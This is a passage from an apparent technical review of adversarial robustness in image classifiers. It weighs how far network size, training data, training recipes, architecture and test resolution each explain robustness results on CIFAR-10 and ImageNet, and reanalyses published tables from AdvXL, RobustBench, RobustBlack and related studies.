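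All these comparisons use the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, so stronger attacks could lower accuracy more at larger budgets. The drop would have to be much bigger to change the earlier conclusions about retention. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues' WRN-34-10 kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy at 16/255 than their ResNet-18 did. To erase that difference, a stronger attack at 16/255 would have to remove about 1.5 points more from the larger network than from the smaller one, which is eight times the largest drop for any plain network at 8/255.

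### Leaderboard entries with added components

The tenth model in the 17-attack test behaves differently. It mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained WRN-70-16 and a ResNet-152 to raise clean accuracy. The full ensemble of attacks lowered its score by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, and it was still losing accuracy late in the sequence. PMA alone was weaker than AutoAttack on this model. On ImageNet, a similar mixture built around a Swin-L had 67.2% accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 58.3% under AutoAttack. A Swin-L alone had 59.3% and 57.3% under the same two attacks.

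RobustBench guards against such overestimates with its Square Attack warning and a column listing the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. In the 2021 version of the benchmark, Croce and colleagues had flagged only one model because of the warning, the defence by Xiao and colleagues. Other attacks lowered the measured accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 entries at the time, all plain networks, by between 0.01 and 0.06 points. They lowered it by over 2 points for MeanSparse, which added a gradient-blocking operation to an already trained network.

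The warning may not appear when Square Attack does no better than AutoAttack's other components, even if better gradient attacks exist. Someone then has to design an attack for that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences this way, even though the developers had attempted adaptive tests themselves. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that such attacks "cannot be automated". A higher AutoAttack score for a network with an extra module is therefore weak evidence of an improvement until someone has attacked the module directly.

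Plain networks have less of this risk. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust models are underconfident, so they are unlikely to have the vanishing gradients that extreme confidence causes. One of the two overconfident models in their comparison was a WRN-28-4 trained to maximise the distance from each image to the decision boundary. With the same number of restarts, that network's accuracy was 50.3% under Auto-PGD and 44.2% under ACG. None of the other 63 models in the ACG study lost more than 1.2 points. The WRN-28-4 was among the smaller networks in the study, so its training method is a more likely cause than its size.

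### What weak attacks miss

Many real attackers have no access to a network's parameters or gradients. In a transfer attack, they create adversarial images on a substitute network, called the surrogate, and hope they also fool the target. In a query attack, they repeatedly submit images to the target and adjust them based on its outputs. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested both kinds against robust ImageNet networks at 4/255. The table gives the success rates of several attacks on models from the benchmark of Liu, Dong and colleagues.

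| Attack | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (transfer) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| TI-FGSM (transfer) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| BASES (transfer and queries) | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack (queries) | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack (full access) | 28.0% | 26.0% | 27.1% | 26.0% |

All four networks resist more than 99% of MI-FGSM attacks, with no apparent effect of size. AutoAttack succeeds about 50 times as often, and the larger network in each pair resists it slightly better. Djilani and colleagues conclude that larger models do not guarantee greater robustness to attackers without full access. That fairly describes these attacks, but an attack that fails on nearly every image can hardly reveal a difference between two networks.

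Weak attacks can even produce the wrong robustness ranking. Among three older adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.5% on a ResNet-18 to 42.9% on a double-width ResNet-50, and Square Attack's fell from 20.6% to 15.1%, but MI-FGSM's rose slightly, from 1.28% to 1.34%. The MI-FGSM images were made on a normally trained surrogate with the same architecture as the larger target, which may have helped them transfer to it.

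An attack's success also depends heavily on how its surrogates were trained. BASES, which combines several surrogates and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight given to each, fooled a normally trained ResNet-50 on 81% of images but Swin-L on only 1.3%. When Djilani and colleagues used robust surrogates, including a Swin-B, the attack's success rate on Swin-L rose to 12.6%.

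## Is it size, or data, training and architecture?

The most robust image classifiers are usually large, but they also tend to have more training data, longer training and better recipes than the smaller ones they outperform. Few published comparisons isolate the effect of size by keeping everything else fixed. On ImageNet, AdvXL's scaling runs and the ablations of Singh and colleagues come closest, because both include experiments that change one thing at a time.

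### AdvXL's scaling runs

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports eight runs, each with a long first stage on small images and a short second stage on 38.4 million full-size ones. ImageNet-1K is the standard dataset, and ImageNet-21K is a larger version with about 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B consist of captioned web images. The conference version revised the accuracies of the first three runs, so the table gives both sets. Image counts include repeats.

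| Network | Training data | First-stage images | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | PGD-20, preprint | PGD-20, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
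| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-B to ViT-L added about 2 points of accuracy. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H took more than three times the compute, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points in the preprint but rose by 0.2 in the conference version. A difference that small means little, because ViT-B's figure moved by 0.5 points between versions. ViT-H even had a small advantage in these runs, because its smaller patches divided each first-stage image into 64 pieces instead of 49.

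On ImageNet-21K, with three times as many first-stage images, the ViT-H beat the ViT-L by 2.2 points. The larger network apparently needed more data before its size helped. The benefit of size may be greater than 2.2 points, because this ViT-H trained on smaller first-stage images than the ViT-L, with 36 patches each instead of 49. In a separate test with ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, the same reduction in patches lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points.

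### How much of the rise comes from size

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 15.7 points in the conference version. One route through the table splits this rise into five steps:

1. Replacing ViT-B with ViT-L on ImageNet-1K adds 2.2 points.
2. Switching the ViT-L to ImageNet-21K, with the same number of training images, adds 1.4.
3. Tripling the length of the first stage adds 2.2.
4. Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H adds 2.2.
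5. Switching the ViT-H to DataComp-1B, with a first stage 6.5 times as long, adds 7.7.

Size changes in steps 1 and 4, which together add 4.4 points, or 28% of the rise. The preprint's figures give the same percentage.

The order of the steps affects the answer, though, because size and data reinforce each other. If both increases in size come first, on ImageNet-1K, they add only 2.4 points (15%), or 1.8 points (12%) with the preprint's figures. If the step from ViT-L to ViT-H comes last, on web images, it could add much more. Nobody trained a ViT-L on DataComp-1B. The nearest substitute, a ViT-L trained on LAION-400M, is 6.0 points below the final ViT-H, but it also processed half as many images in training, and they came from a different collection. Even if size explained all 6.0 points, the two size steps would account for 8.2 of the 15.7 points, about half.

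Two of the runs used similar amounts of compute. The ViT-L on LAION-400M took 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and reached 62.2%, while the ViT-H on ImageNet-21K took 8.1 × 10¹⁹ and reached 60.5%. The smaller network did better with more than three times as many images, much as the compute-optimal wide ResNets did on CIFAR-10.

### The parameter count of ViT-H

The cleanest size comparison in AdvXL is still the step from ViT-H to ViT-g, which adds 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Whether that is a good gain for the increase in size depends on how much larger ViT-g is, and both versions of the paper list ViT-H at 304 million parameters, which is almost certainly wrong.

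A standard ViT-L has about that many parameters. The download page for the trained ViT-H, UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-H14*, lists a 2.53 GB file. The file stores each parameter as a 4-byte floating-point number, so the model has about 632 million parameters. The training compute is consistent with this figure. The ViT-g used 1.6 times as much compute as the ViT-H on the same images, and its 1,013 million parameters are 1.6 times 632 million.

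The 1.2-point gain therefore came from a 1.6-fold increase in size, not the printed 3.3-fold increase. If accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, a tenfold increase in size would add about 5.9 points, compared with 2.3 under the printed figure. Both extrapolations are shaky because the difference between two accuracies measured on 5,000 images can have a standard error of up to 0.9 points.

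### Better recipes at a fixed size

Singh and colleagues improved two small ImageNet networks without making them appreciably larger. They started from random weights, trained for 50 epochs at 4/255 and cropped the images at random. Then they made four changes:

- A convolutional stem replaces the network's first layer. A standard ConvNeXt begins by cutting the image into separate 4 × 4 squares. The new stem uses two overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions instead, and adds about 0.1% to the ConvNeXt's parameters.
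- Clean pre-training starts adversarial training from a network that already classifies normal ImageNet images well.
- Heavy augmentation distorts the training images, blends pairs of them and pastes parts of one into another.
- Longer training means 300 epochs instead of 50.

Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it. Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ2.

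| Change | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | ViT-S, ℓ∞ | ViT-S, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 37.1% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 35.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.4% | 39.2% |
| Clean pre-training | 42.2% | 42.4% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Longer training | 49.5% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The ConvNeXt-T gained 12.4 points under ℓ∞ and the ViT-S gained 16.3. By comparison, tripling the size of the ConvNeXt, from T to B, added 6.9 points when both networks had the stem, clean pre-training, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs of training. With the full recipe, the 29-million-parameter ConvNeXt-T also beat an XCiT-L (47.6%) and a modified ResNet called RobArch-L (48.9%), each with 104 million parameters. Comparing published networks from different teams can therefore hide the benefit of size or greatly exaggerate it.

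The effect of each change also depends on the others. Heavy augmentation added 5.3 points to the ConvNeXt-T but nothing to the ViT-S, which seems to need longer training to benefit. Without clean pre-training, the ConvNeXt failed to train under heavy augmentation.

Extra data seems to help mainly when the network is trained on it adversarially. In three tests by Singh and colleagues, starting from weights pre-trained normally on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K changed robust accuracy by −0.4 to +0.2 points. In AdvXL, where the ViT-L was trained adversarially on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset added 1.1 to 1.4 points with no extra training. The networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

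### Size and unseen norms

With basic training, the stem improved the ConvNeXt-T by only 0.5 points under ℓ∞, the norm used in training, but by 11.3 under ℓ2 and 9.8 under ℓ1. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

A small change in architecture can thus affect robustness to unseen norms more than a large change in size does, and can even determine whether size seems to matter. The next table shows how many points each network gained when Singh and colleagues made it three to four times as large and trained it with the same 50-epoch recipe.

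| Networks | Gain under ℓ∞, 4/255 | Gain under ℓ2, 2 | Gain under ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, T to B, standard first layer | 7.8 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt, T to B, convolutional stem | 6.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| ViT, S to B, standard first layer | 10.8 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| ViT, S to B, convolutional stem | 8.6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Larger networks with the standard first layer gained more robustness under the unseen norms than under ℓ∞, as the optimistic view predicts. With the convolutional stem they gained less, and the ConvNeXt gained almost nothing under ℓ1. Size may partly make up for a weakness of the standard first layer that the stem removes with almost no extra computation. Architecture also matters, because size still helped the ViT under every norm, with or without the stem. The two ViTs started from weights pre-trained with different recipes, which may explain some of the difference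 between them.

### Why larger test images raise ℓ2 accuracy

The effect of image resolution can also be mistaken for an effect of scale. A fixed ℓ2 budget is spread over more pixels in a larger image, so a budget of 2 at 336 × 336 is equivalent, per pixel, to a budget of 1.33 (2 × 224/336) at 224 × 224.

Enlarging an attacked image shows the same thing. If each side grows by half, the perturbation covers 2.25 times as many pixels. Its ℓ2 norm grows by a factor of 1.5, the square root of 2.25, so an attack that used all of an ℓ2 budget of 2 would need a budget of 3. Its ℓ1 norm grows by a factor of 2.25, so an ℓ1 budget of 75 at 336 × 336 is equivalent to only about 33 at 224 × 224. An ℓ∞ budget does not shrink like this, because the attacker can still change every value by 4/255.

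The same ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, for example, gained 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1 when tested on larger images, but only 1.7 under ℓ∞. The preprint gives the larger test size as 336 × 336 and the conference version as 320 × 320. At 320 × 320, the equivalent ℓ2 budget would be 1.4 instead of 1.33, which hardly affects the explanation.

Singh and colleagues checked the effect on their own networks by raising the ℓ2 budget in proportion to the image's side length. Larger images then gave only marginal gains in ℓ2 accuracy, so most of the ConvNeXt-L's 9-point rise is probably due to a weaker attack.

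### AdvXL's lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1

AdvXL's networks finished training at 336 × 336, so their ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests were probably easier than tests at 224 × 224. This would inflate the ViT-g's 21-point ℓ2 lead over a ConvNeXt-B tested at 224 × 224, but not the 14.2-point lead in the paper's abstract, which is over the ConvNeXt-L tested on larger images.

But that lead comes from comparing a ViT with a ConvNeXt, and ViTs tend to do better under ℓ2 and ℓ1 for a given ℓ∞ accuracy. AdvXL's comparison omits Singh and colleagues' strongest ViT, a ViT-B with a convolutional stem and 87 million parameters.

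| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B + ConvStem, 224 × 224 | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| Difference (points) | 16.3 | 14.1 | 14.6 |

AdvXL's ViT-g improved on this ViT-B less under the unseen norms than under ℓ∞, even though larger images probably made the unseen attacks weaker. Its greater lead over earlier ConvNeXts under ℓ2 and ℓ1 is therefore weak evidence that scale helps most against new attacks. The gains under ℓ2 and ℓ1 are still large in absolute terms, so much of the extra robustness carries over, but size, more data and longer training all contributed to them.

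### ConvNeXt, ViT and wide ResNet

The more robust architecture can change with scale. In AdvXL's runs on ImageNet-1K, a ConvNeXt-B had 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20, 1.2 to 1.7 points more than the ViT-B. With LAION-400M added to the training data, the ViT-L reached 62.2% and the ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. The ViT-L has about 50% more parameters than the ConvNeXt-L, which may explain part of its lead. Both network size and training data grew between the two comparisons, so it is unclear which of them reversed the order.

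Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that data matters more than size. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 on different mixtures of real images and images generated by a diffusion model. After 1,000 epochs, its accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.9% when trained on real images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic. This 17-point gap is many times larger than the 0.9 points gained by using the larger ViT-L/2 in equally long runs. Early stopping would probably have narrowed the gap, because long adversarial training on few images causes overfitting and the team tested the final network.

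With enough synthetic images, the ViT-B/2 also slightly outperformed a much larger wide ResNet. It reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack with 85 million parameters, while a WRN-70-16 with 267 million reached 70.69%. Both trained for 2,000 epochs with the same 50 million synthetic images, and the ViT used 44% less compute per image. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal, at 42.74% and 42.67%. Parameter count therefore predicts robustness poorly when architectures differ.

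The two networks came from different teams, and Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings for the ViT. Their choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, was essential. The ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% accuracy on clean images with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for wide ResNets, but 94.4% with a newer optimiser called Lion. Switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion raised its AutoAttack accuracy by just 0.1 points. Training both architectures with the older optimiser would therefore have shown a large advantage for the wide ResNet that came mostly from the training settings.

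Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, compared size within and between families of mostly small convolutional networks. Larger networks tended to keep more of their clean accuracy under attack within a family, but size had little correlation with robustness between families. They propose another measure, effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the parameter directions that the data have pinned down:

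$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

Each λ is the curvature of the loss in one direction of parameter space, and z is a constant. A direction with a λ much larger than z adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a flat direction adds nearly 0. For a ResNet-18, adversarial weight perturbation lowered the measure by 24% on average, and adding data lowered it by 29%. Networks with lower values tended to be more robust. The measure may capture effects of data and training that a parameter count misses. However, Khachaturov and Mullins did not test large networks, and a correlation does not show that lowering the measure makes a network more robust.

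### The opposite result without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about size and data. It fits the average attack success rate on 36 vision models, in percent, with

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

where D is the number of training images and N the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters would lower the success rate by 12.5 points, and ten times as much data by only 0.5. When the study fitted data alone, the same increase seemed to be worth 3.2 points, because larger models usually have more training data.

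However, the study lists none of the 36 models as adversarially trained, and its attacks use no gradients. A network can learn to handle colour shifts, masks and noise from varied normal images, but it must train on attacked images to resist worst-case perturbations.

The fit also treats every training image as equally useful. The model with the lowest success rate, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse. Differences in data quality can hide the benefit of more data, so the small coefficient for D does not contradict the large gains from data in AdvXL.
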